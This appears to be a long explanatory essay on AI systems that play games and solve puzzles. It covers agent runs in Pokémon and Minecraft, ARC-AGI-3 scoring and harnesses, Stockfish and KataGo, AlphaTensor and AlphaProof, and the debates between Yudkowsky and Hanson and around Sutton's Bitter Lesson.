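In Pokémon role-playing games, no single decision is very hard, but a player has to explore, train a team and remember where to go next for dozens of hours. GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). How impressive such a result is depends on the harness. The prompt for one successful Pokémon run went through many revisions and included a reminder to use Surf, the move for crossing water, on long journeys. A model with that prompt has less to work out than one that receives only the screen.

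### Four agents finish Minecraft

Players finish Minecraft by defeating the Ender Dragon. They first have to make tools, open a portal to the Nether, and collect materials there for Eyes of Ender. The eyes lead to an underground stronghold and open a second portal, to the End, where ten crystals keep healing the dragon. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) describes how four copies of a general-purpose coding agent did all this in 27 hours and 14 minutes.

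Each agent controlled its character by writing short JavaScript programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots. After each program, the agent read a text report of its position, health, inventory and any errors, then wrote the next one. It never saw the screen. The library provides actions such as digging a block or crafting an item, and a plug-in finds walking routes, but the agents decided what to do and in what order.

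Their instructions about the game were a single paragraph, which told them to defeat the dragon by any means that survival mode allowed and to divide the work as they liked. The instructions shared by every environment told them to check their results, build reusable tools and record lessons in a shared memory. The world was randomly generated, cheat commands were off, and no person intervened.

| Time since the first program | What happened |
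|---|---|
| 10 minutes | One agent proposes roles in the game's chat, and another soon answers with a different plan |
| 1 h 42 min | The team opens the portal to the Nether |
| 5 h 30 min | Fifteen ender pearls are in a shared chest |
| 10 h 46 min | One agent calculates where the stronghold is |
| 13 h 17 min | The portal to the End is open |
| About 21 hours | One agent realises that the crystals are healing the dragon |
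| 27 h 14 min | The dragon dies |

Some of the solutions were clever. A thrown Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold, so one agent threw two from different places, recorded their flight every 50 milliseconds and calculated where their paths would cross. The calculated point was 1.3 kilometres from the team's village and 43 metres from the portal room. To collect pearls, the agents built shelters with ceilings two blocks high. Endermen, the tall creatures that drop the pearls, came to attack but could not fit inside.

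The agents also learned from one another. Nineteen minutes into the run, one of them warned the others about a quirk in how Mineflayer crafts items, and a function that avoids it ended up in 655 programs. When an agent drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender, two agents told a third exactly where the eyes were and when they would vanish. The third agent recovered them two and a half minutes before that time.

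Progress was often slow and clumsy. The characters died 605 times, and 22% of the 2,783 programs ended in an error. The fight in the End took nearly 14 hours, and the dragon killed the characters 69 times. When the dragon got stuck, all four jumped into the void so that the End, once empty, would reset. The agents eventually climbed to the crystals on stacks of dirt and destroyed them all. The last attacker had 2.5 of its 20 health points left when the dragon died.

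The run used about 1.35 billion tokens of input and 16 million of output. At Google's list prices, this would cost $520 at the introductory rate or $1,040 at the standard rate. Human players typically take about 45 hours to finish the game, although the record for a random world is under seven minutes. Four agents worked in parallel for a total of 109 player-hours, so their time is not directly comparable with a human player's.

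The agents had several advantages over ordinary players. Through Mineflayer, they could detect blocks hidden behind solid rock and read the dragon's internal state. They played on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player. Gemini had also learned a great deal about both Minecraft and Mineflayer in training. Faldor and colleagues say that the run does not test whether the model can play a game it has never seen, and that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder. The result comes from a single run, though it was the first they tried.

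Other projects had already defeated the dragon with more help. In September 2026, a Claude Opus 5 agent did so on Normal difficulty, using 37 high-level commands made for Minecraft. Another project used a world chosen in advance and set the game to Peaceful. *OpenKAGE* (2026) describes a different group of agents that used Mineflayer and had some of the game's rules in their standing instructions, such as how dark a place must be for monsters to appear. The Gemini team needed less help from its researchers because the model had learned such facts from what people had written about the game.

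### ARC-AGI-3 and games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, designed ARC-AGI-3 to test what a model does when its training has not covered the game, which Minecraft cannot test. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 small games, 25 public and 110 private. Players press a few keys or click on a cell of a coloured grid.

The designers left out words, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys or flowers, so players can rely only on basic ideas like objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows the player how the game works, and later ones combine what the player has learned. To check that two games differed, the designers asked whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

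Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

The score rewards players for needing few actions. *VISTA* (2026), which describes another harness for these games, gives the official formula for a completed level:

level score = min( 1.15, (h / a)² )

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is roughly the median number taken by people who completed that level the first time they played the game. If people needed 10 actions and the model needed 20, it scores 0.25. If the model needed 100, it scores 0.01. An unfinished level scores zero.

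Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose the human figure is 10 actions on every level, and a model takes 10, 10, 20 and 8 actions on the first four levels but fails the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 1.15 and 0, so its game score is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 4.6) / 15, or about 56%. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/15 here. The final result is the average over all the games.

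A score of 100% therefore means matching the human figure throughout. The typical person would score lower, because the figure excludes everyone who gave up on a level.

### From half a percent to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on 55 of the private games, with two harnesses and six reasoning levels.

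| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

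In the Provider Adapter, more reasoning made the test cheaper, probably because the model wasted fewer actions. At maximum effort, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

People were still far cheaper. Testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they completed it, while the 99.9% result cost about $340 per game.

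GPT-6 Astra kept very compact notes. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record the turn, its position, what it was carrying and the direction it faced. When a third harness let it run code, it built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

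ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores for later models and some weaker ones:

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 97.72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 72.44% |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 10.05% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 17 October | 5.81% |

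*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score came from the Provider Adapter. The list omits the harness used for each result, so the differences between the top three mean little. The gap between them and the other models is much more important. DeepSeek's model solves 94.5% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which show a few examples and ask for one answer, but it can barely play these games. Broad pretraining alone evidently does not produce a good player of unfamiliar games.

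The strongest models may also have had practice with similar games. The technical report warns that developers can train models on large numbers of generated lookalike puzzles, and argues that this had in effect happened with the first two ARC tests, whether or not developers intended it. While solving one ARC puzzle, Gemini 3 used the right colour for each number, although its prompt never said which colour each number stood for. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful but does not rule it out.

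ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but not proof of general intelligence, because the games are small and fully predictable and have fixed goals.

### Why the harness changes the score

GPT-6 Astra's two sets of results came from the same weights and games. In the Standard harness, the model gets a very short prompt and can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and compacts long conversations.

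OpenAI had complained about this in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The Decoder explains that the official harness was discarding the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI reports that scores tripled with retained reasoning and compaction. It also reports that the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific features makes the comparison fair. It now publishes results from both setups.

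A shared, minimal harness is better for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter seems fair for judging what a model can do in a new game, because its features were not made for these games and would help just as much with a long programming job.

Scores from harnesses designed around the games require more caution. Researchers built some of these harnesses before the launch, looking at only three of the public games. One raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but the score on a further game stayed at 0%. The high score therefore depended heavily on people choosing a strategy that happened to suit that game.

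Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), had models write each game's rules as a program and use it to plan, much as Twin does. They reached 99% with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores on the public games aren't comparable to results from a single attempt at the private games, because the public games are easier and the team used a stronger model or setting to rerun any game that scored below 80, then kept the better result.

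ARC Prize also runs a competition for systems that work offline. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, far above the launch scores of the large commercial models but well below their latest scores.

### The cost of slow thinking

In ARC-AGI-3, the grid stays still however long a model thinks, and thinking does not count as an action. Chess without a clock also gives players unlimited time to think, but most video games continue while the player decides what to do.

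In the Gamer tests, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 34.5 points when games kept running while it thought, compared with 4.4 for a small policy trained to play. GPT-6 Astra had the same difficulty with the generated minigames that Luo and colleagues describe. A large model may write several paragraphs before it acts, and its plan may be out of date by the time it finishes, while a small policy can choose an action almost at once.

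In a real-time game, more reasoning can improve a model's decisions but still make it play worse, because the game continues while it reasons. A small, fast model like the one in SIMA 2 shortens the delay. NitroGen paused the game, which works for testing but not for playing against people.

The Minecraft agents used another partial solution, writing programs that typically ran for half a minute so that the model did not have to choose every step. Each character still had a program running only about 40% of the time, because the agent spent the rest reading results, thinking and writing code. The agents also wrote functions that stayed active between programs, including one that kept a character afloat in water. Such code can react while the model is busy, but only to dangers the model has written it to handle. Monsters caused most of the 605 deaths, and the long delays probably contributed.

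### What people no longer have to supply

A general-purpose model may need no written rules, demonstrations or further training to play a new game. Its weights don't change, so it needs no reward to learn from, though people usually tell it the goal. In ARC-AGI-3, players are not told the goal and find out that they have succeeded only when a level ends.

Most of the remaining work is connecting the model to the game. This takes little work for ARC-AGI-3, because all 135 games share one kind of grid and a handful of actions. Minecraft needed Mineflayer, a library that volunteers wrote for that game and that would be useless in StarCraft. A model could use the screen and keyboard instead, but it would then have to recognise objects, aim and react quickly.

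A general-purpose model's reasoning also costs money every time it plays. AlphaZero was expensive to train, but the finished player could use what it had learned in every game. A general-purpose model starts each unfamiliar game without that training and has to work out the rules as it plays, which cost hundreds of dollars per game in the ARC tests. Saved notes and programs can save it some of this work the next time, as they did for the Minecraft agents within a single run.

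## Specialised systems that use the same methods and stay narrow

General-purpose models can play chess, but the strongest player in late 2026 is Stockfish, a free program that volunteers maintain and that can do nothing else. It uses alpha-beta search, as Deep Blue did, and a learned neural network, as AlphaZero did, and it is as narrow as either of them. Many other systems built with the methods in this history are also narrow, including several that have nothing to do with games.

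### Stockfish's small network

Until 2020 Stockfish scored positions with a hand-written evaluation function. AlphaZero's large network judged positions better, but it was far too slow for a program that examines millions of positions a second on an ordinary processor. In 2018 Yu Nasu, who worked on shogi programs, designed a network fast enough for such programs, called the efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE. It does most of its computation once and then updates the result after each move.

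Stockfish's first network encoded the board twice, once from each player's side. Each encoding had one input for every combination of the king's square, another piece and that piece's square. According to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021), this made 41,024 inputs, and only those matching a piece on the board were nonzero. The first layer turned them into 256 numbers by adding up a set of weights for each piece.

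Suppose White's king is on e1 and a white pawn moves from e2 to e4. On White's side, the input for a pawn on e2 switches off and the input for a pawn on e4 switches on. If one of the 256 numbers was 0.40, and the weights for the two inputs are 0.05 and 0.12, the new number is 0.40 − 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.47. Updating all 256 takes 512 additions and subtractions. Adding up the weights of all 30 pieces from scratch would take 7,680 additions, and multiplying every input by its weights, zeros included, would take more than ten million multiplications. A capture changes one more input. When a king moves, every input on its own side changes, so the program has to recalculate that side's numbers from scratch.

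The later layers are small, with about 17,000 multiplications in all, and produce a single score. Unlike AlphaZero's network, this one doesn't output move probabilities, and the alpha-beta search determines which positions to examine.

*Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced in August 2020 that Stockfish had added a neural network to evaluate positions. The network had learned to predict the scores that a moderately deep search gave to millions of positions. In 60,000 test games against the version with the hand-written evaluation, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 Elo points. The developers kept both at first, and *Stockfish NNUE* describes a version that used the network when the two sides had similar material and the faster hand-written function otherwise. But the network kept improving, and by the time the developers deleted the hand-written function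 in the summer of 2023, that function was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to Lichess' *SF wiki exploration*. Version 16.1 was the first release without it.

Stockfish remained just as specialised after it lost its hand-written evaluation. Its inputs are chess pieces on chess squares, and its search generates chess moves. Recent versions are in some respects more specific to chess. Stockfish 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, added others for pairs of pawns. NNUE moved easily from shogi to chess, but the trained networks did not carry over, so people had to define new inputs and train again.

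### Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is closer to AlphaZero. Volunteers began it in 2018 to reproduce DeepMind's results in chess, and by June 2025 it had played more than 2.5 billion games against itself on volunteers' computers. Like AlphaZero, it relies on a large network and examines far fewer positions than Stockfish. It needs a graphics processor to play at its best.

Stockfish and Leela have often met in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a 100-game match. While Stockfish used its hand-written evaluation, each won two of their four finals. Since adopting NNUE, Stockfish has won all nine of their finals, by margins from 52–48 to 58.5–41.5. Leela did not reach the 2026 final. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* gives the qualifying scores as 35 points for Stockfish, 34 for a newcomer called Reckless and 31 for Leela. Stockfish then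 beat Reckless 59–41, as Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports.

Leela is not far behind, however. According to a post in TalkChess' *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), it took half the points in its games against Stockfish in the qualifying league, though they played only a few. The programs also run on different kinds of processor, so the result depends partly on the hardware the organisers provide.

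Stockfish's lead is also partly due to Leela. The developers trained version 18's network on over 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated, and for version 19 they used a strong Leela network to score hundreds of billions. AlphaZero's method produced a network that evaluates chess positions accurately but slowly, and Stockfish's developers compressed much of that ability into a network fast enough to use at every step of a search. Stockfish's victories are good evidence that this combination works, but poor evidence that a small network and alpha-beta search would have learned as much without Leela's evaluations.

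### Speed and cost

On the most powerful hardware, Stockfish searches more than 500 million positions a second, over twice as many as Deep Blue. Stockfish also runs on phones and in web browsers, where it is still stronger than any person.

A language model that uses 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token, and it may write thousands of tokens before it chooses a move. Stockfish's first network needed about 36,000 operations to score a position after an ordinary move. By this rough calculation, the network could score more than five million positions with the operations needed for one token, not counting the computation for the search. Even a general model that played chess as well as Stockfish would be an inefficient way to get a chess move.

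Developing the specialist took a lot of computation. Stockfish's volunteers test nearly every change by playing thousands of games, and by November 2026 they had used more than 20,900 years of processor time and played 10.3 billion games. But that computation is spread across everyone who uses the program, and each further move takes almost no processor time.

### What KataGo's training left out

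David Wu released KataGo, the leading free Go program, in 2019, and volunteers now supply the computing power for its training. It learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did, but Wu gave it some Go knowledge, such as inputs that mark ladders, and made the training far more efficient. One KataGo network can play on boards of different sizes and under several sets of rules, so it is a little broader than AlphaZero's Go player. It is much stronger than any professional in ordinary play.

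Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. They kept KataGo's weights fixed and had the attacker play against it repeatedly. The attacker used a tree search like AlphaZero's, except that it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

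The first attack won more than 99% of games against KataGo playing without search, but many Go players thought the wins hardly counted. The attacker took one corner and scattered a few hopeless stones elsewhere. KataGo evaluated the rest of the board as safely its own and passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. Human players would have removed the hopeless stones and declared KataGo the winner, but the computer rules used in the match left them on the board, so KataGo lost most of its territory.

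Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing too early and trained a new attacker, which won by capturing stones, so its wins did not depend on the choice of scoring rules. It lets KataGo surround a small group so that KataGo's own stones form a ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo keeps treating the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. More search helped only somewhat, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

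The attacker loses to human amateurs. But Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the strategy from its games and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on an online server.

The likely cause is the gap in self-play that Unverzagt reproduced in noughts and crosses. If a program never builds such rings when playing against itself, its training doesn't correct how it misjudges them.

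If that is right, adding the missing positions should help, and it partly did. Tom Tseng and colleagues, including Wang, tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), training a new attacker against each improved program.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers added positions from the ring attack to its training | 91% |
| Researchers trained attacker and defender in turn, for several rounds | 81% |
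| Researchers replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against the attacks used in training. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, so the defended programs had learned to recognise particular rings rather than the general danger. The third defence used a transformer to test whether convolution caused the weakness, since a ring is not a local pattern. A transformer can compare distant points directly, but it had the same weakness.

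KataGo's failure is therefore a second kind of narrowness, within the one game it was built for. Training on a huge number of practice games made it superhuman in the positions that came up in them, but it still played worse than an amateur in some other positions. The experiments do not show that a broader system would be safer, since nobody tested one that plays Go at this level. The attackers also needed a fixed copy of KataGo to practise on. Someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games will probably never encounter this problem.

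### MuZero and video compression

DeepMind's researchers also applied these methods outside games. Amol Mandhane and colleagues (2022) used MuZero to control compression in VP9, a video format that YouTube uses. Compression software has to decide how much detail to keep in each frame. Keeping more makes the file larger, and bits used on one frame are not available for later ones. The researchers treated each video as a game and each choice of compression level for the next frame as a move.

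Scoring was the difficult part because some videos are much harder to compress than others. A good result for a football match might be a terrible one for a slide show. MuZero therefore competed with its own past results on the same video. Each attempt counted as a win or a loss, as in a board game, and MuZero won if it achieved better quality within the size limit.

MuZero reduced video file sizes by an average of 6.28% compared with the usual control software, at the same measured quality. DeepMind later reported a 4% reduction on a portion of YouTube's traffic. Savings of this size matter only because people watch so much video, which also made it worthwhile to train a system for this task alone.

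### AlphaTensor and multiplication as a game

AlphaTensor searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Computers do this constantly in graphics, simulations and neural networks. The standard method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices uses eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven and some extra additions. The saving grows for large matrices, because a program can divide them into blocks and apply Strassen's method to the blocks, then to the blocks within those.

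Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such tricks into a game for one player. A smaller problem shows how it works. Suppose a program must calculate two results from the numbers a, b, c and d:

- first result: ac − bd
- second result: ad + bc

These are the two parts of the product of two complex numbers, and the obvious method needs four multiplications. The game goes like this:

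1. The state is whatever remains to be calculated. At the start, that is both results in full.
2. A move is one multiplication. The player chooses a combination of a and b, multiplies it by a combination of c and d, and decides how many times the product counts towards each result.
3. The program subtracts the product from what remains.
4. The game ends when nothing remains. Each move costs one point, so the best score goes to the method with the fewest multiplications.

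A solution with three moves looks like this:

| Move | Remaining in first result | Remaining in second result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ac − bd | ad + bc |
| (a + b)(c + d), counted once in the second result | ac − bd | −ac − bd |
| ac, counted +1 in the first and −1 in the second | −bd | −bd |
| bd, counted −1 in both | 0 | 0 |

The first move leaves terms that the next two moves can remove from both results at once. Four terms still remain after the first move, so a player has to look ahead to see that it makes progress. AlphaTensor looked ahead using a version of AlphaZero's tree search.

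For matrix multiplication, the state is a three-dimensional block of numbers that records what remains after each move. AlphaTensor often has more than a trillion possible moves, so its network picks a sample of them for the search. Fawzi and colleagues also gave it easy practice positions with known solutions, which they made by choosing random moves and adding up the products.

| Matrices | Fewest multiplications known before | AlphaTensor |
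|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 5 | 48 | 47 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 5 | 80 | 76 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0 | 49 | 47 |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5, in the same arithmetic | 98 | 96 |

The 4 × 4 result attracted the most attention, but it doesn't apply to ordinary numbers. Fewer multiplications don't guarantee a faster program, because additions and moving data take time too. So in a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded AlphaTensor for measured speed on particular chips, and it found methods that multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than the usual ones.

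A single AlphaTensor network handled every size up to five, so it covered a family of tasks. It could not have sorted a list.

### AlphaDev and AlphaProof

In 2023, Daniel Mankowitz and colleagues described AlphaDev, which writes sorting programs. Its state is an unfinished program and the contents of the computer's memory, each move adds one processor instruction, and the score depends on whether the program sorts test lists correctly and how fast it is. For lists of three items, it found a program with 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. The maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted AlphaDev's routines, which made sorting up to 70% faster for very short lists. Sorting lists of more than 250,000 items also became about 1.7% faster, because programs that sort long lists call the short routines many times.

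AlphaProof proves theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The state is what remains to be proved, a move is a line of proof, and Lean checks whether each move is legal and the proof is complete. Because a proof can begin in endlessly many ways, the network that suggests moves started as a language model trained on code and mathematics. DeepMind also used another model to translate about a million problems into some 80 million Lean versions for AlphaProof to train on. For a hard problem, AlphaProof generated variations and trained on those before trying again.

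At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. The system took up to three days to solve some of them, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six.

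### General models overtake them in mathematics

More general systems soon caught up with AlphaTensor and AlphaProof. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which general-purpose Gemini models write and repeatedly revise programs, and a scoring program keeps the best. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where AlphaTensor had not improved on 49, even though nobody had trained Gemini on AlphaTensor's game. AlphaEvolve also improved the scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres.

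Two months later, general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, without translation into Lean, and kept to the contestants' time limit. The contest's graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI hired former medallists to mark its own.

The comparison with AlphaProof is not exact, because the problems were different. Google had also prepared its model for the Olympiad by giving it a collection of good solutions and some general advice on the problems. But the model was still a version of Gemini, and the improvement in speed and convenience was too large for an easier exam to explain. General models have since moved on from competition problems to famous open problems.

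The general models still use part of the specialists' method, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. AlphaEvolve still needs people to write a scoring program for each new problem, as AlphaTensor needed a score for its game.

### Why some specialists have lasted

Chess engines have kept their lead and specialised mathematical systems have lost theirs, although both had exact rules and a reliable score. The main difference seems to be how often people need the same task done. Stockfish evaluates billions of positions, so saving a few microseconds on each is worth years of work. A video service also handles so many frames that small savings on each one are worth the effort.

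A theorem needs to be proved only once, so it matters little if the proof costs hundreds of dollars. The next theorem may need ideas from a different branch of mathematics, which favours a model with broad training. AlphaTensor and AlphaDev similarly produced short algorithms that anyone could use afterwards without the system that found them. Computers still run AlphaDev's sorting routines, and they would run an improved version the same way whether a specialist or a general model found it.

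Time limits also favour specialised systems. A chess engine has to judge a position in about a microsecond, and a video controller has to act without delaying the next frame, whereas a mathematician can wait a day for an answer. The specialised systems that last also work on tasks that hardly change. The rules of chess have long been stable, so Stockfish's developers can keep refining a network that would be useless if the pieces moved differently.

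## Arguments over whether specialised systems give way to general ones

Chess has kept its specialised programs, while mathematics has mostly lost them. Writers on AI have argued since at least 2008 about which outcome to expect elsewhere, and several have used game programs as evidence. A narrow system can give way to a general one by three routes:

- Extension: someone adds abilities to the system itself, for instance by training the same weights on new tasks or connecting them to new tools.
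- Reuse: someone takes the method behind the system and builds a broader one. The original stays as narrow as before.
- Replacement: a general system takes over the job. The narrow system could still do it, but people no longer have a reason to use it.

Adding draughts to Stockfish would be extension. Using its training method to build a new program for both chess and draughts would be reuse. It would be replacement if a chatbot came to play better chess than Stockfish at the same speed and cost.

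### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson began debating in 2008 whether one AI system could suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky called this "FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes his definition, which is a fast, local increase in capability over weeks or hours. He expected it to come from an AI that improved itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that DeepMind's new Go program favoured his side even though it did not improve itself:

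1. On Hanson's view, as Yudkowsky understood it, progress in any field needs accumulated knowledge of that field and special-purpose parts from many companies. This should stop one laboratory from advancing quickly in many fields at once.
2. People had accumulated knowledge of Go for centuries. AlphaGo Zero discarded all of it and played better than its predecessors.
3. AlphaGo Zero was also simpler than the original AlphaGo, with one network instead of two, and a single laboratory built it.
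4. Go programs went from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years.
5. So accumulated knowledge and a market of specialised suppliers are weaker barriers to rapid progress than Hanson supposed.

Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI. He also admitted that he had lost money betting against AlphaGo's rate of progress, so events had supported his position more strongly than he had expected.

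The second premise needs some qualification. As Marcus objected, AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and a tree search. It also learned from far more experience than a person could get, playing 4.9 million games in three days. Someone who played one game an hour without sleeping would need about 560 years to play that many.

Hanson replied that the debate was about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Programmers had long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists. AlphaGo Zero was a good new tool, but he saw no reason to think it was close to the last one anybody would need. Most useful software combines many simple tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is usually the main difficulty. The best evidence would therefore be how complicated strong, broad systems turn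 out to be, rather than the simplicity of a narrow Go program.

Two months later, AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, and in 2019 MuZero extended it to Atari. Both results support Yudkowsky's view that a simple design could achieve a great deal. But each game still needed its own trained player, so the results did little to answer Hanson's point about breadth.

General-purpose models provide a better test. One reader who leaned towards Hanson had said they would change their mind if AI systems kept becoming more capable over many years without becoming more complicated. The models of 2026 come fairly close. OpenAI did not assemble GPT-6 Astra from separate programs for mazes, chess and coding. Luo and colleagues point out that the same models now build games as well as play them. They cite an Anthropic engineer's report that Claude Fable 5.2 made the first version of a browser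 shooting game from one prompt in about eight hours. Longterm Wiki quotes Yudkowsky saying after GPT-3 that he had been vindicated, because Hanson had expected developers to need separate training for many domains.

Other results support Hanson's view. AlphaGo Zero learned without human knowledge, but the general-purpose models start with a vast amount of it. Gemini's Minecraft agents drew on what people had written about the purpose of an Eye of Ender.

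No single laboratory has kept a long lead, either. Yudkowsky suggested that DeepMind's special chips or expertise might explain why others couldn't simply build AlphaGo Zero. Volunteers began reproducing AlphaZero's results in chess the following year. On ARC-AGI-3, models from Google and Anthropic came close to GPT-6 Astra's score within about two months. Several other companies were still far behind, which left a small group in the lead. A two-month lead might matter much more if the leading AI were rapidly improving itself, which was the case Yudkowsky mainly had in mind.

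According to Longterm Wiki, an analysis on the forum LessWrong found that Hanson's specific predictions had done slightly better overall than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky has been closer to right on the narrower question of whether one design could cover many fields. Hanson was right that accumulated human knowledge would matter a great deal, although the models learned it from text without anyone having to write it into them field by field.

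### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, drew a broader conclusion from much of the same history. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he makes four observations about AI research:

1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
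4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses search and learning to take advantage of more computation.

The underlying reason, Sutton says, is that computation keeps getting cheaper. If researchers had a fixed amount of it, adding knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But much more becomes available in only slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Sutton concludes that people should give programs methods for making discoveries, not the discoveries themselves. Besides chess and Go, he cites computer vision and speech recognition. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

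Go fits this account very well, but chess fits it less well, at least in 1997. Sutton credits Deep Blue's victory to massive search and describes the researchers who preferred human knowledge as bad losers. But Deep Blue's builders spent most of the time between the two Kasparov matches on its hand-designed evaluation function, and their tests suggested that this work helped. Stockfish fits better, because its developers deleted their hand-written evaluation once a learned network had far surpassed it.

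Sutton uses "general methods" to mean procedures such as search and learning, which can produce narrow systems. Stockfish, for example, relies on both but plays only chess. Cheaper computation helps Stockfish as well as its general-purpose rivals, so Sutton's lesson gives no particular reason to expect a chatbot to replace it.

One objection is that larger systems absorbed human knowledge rather than replacing it, a view that You On AI's *The Bitter Lesson* attributes to historians of the field. This describes the language models well but AlphaGo Zero poorly. The objection does not refute Sutton, who argued against knowledge that researchers put in by hand. But anyone who summarises his lesson as "computation beats knowledge" will misunderstand why a language model can play a game it was not built for.

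It is also unclear what counts as built-in knowledge. Sutton treats modern vision networks as a success for general methods, although he notes that they have convolution built in. Marcus listed convolution among the things DeepMind had built into its Go programs. If a researcher's idea can count as a general method whenever it works, Sutton's lesson becomes hard to test.

More computation is not always enough. MuZero scored nothing at Montezuma's Revenge despite an enormous amount of play, and DreamerV3 needed rewards that people had chosen for the steps towards a diamond. NitroGen trained on far more recorded play than Script2Play but did much worse on unfamiliar games, though those games were closer to what Script2Play had trained on. Sutton agrees that human knowledge is useful in the short term, and he could reply that human help such as DreamerV3's rewards belongs to that period. But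 he does not say how long the long run is, so no particular failure can count against his argument.

### Gwern on tools and agents

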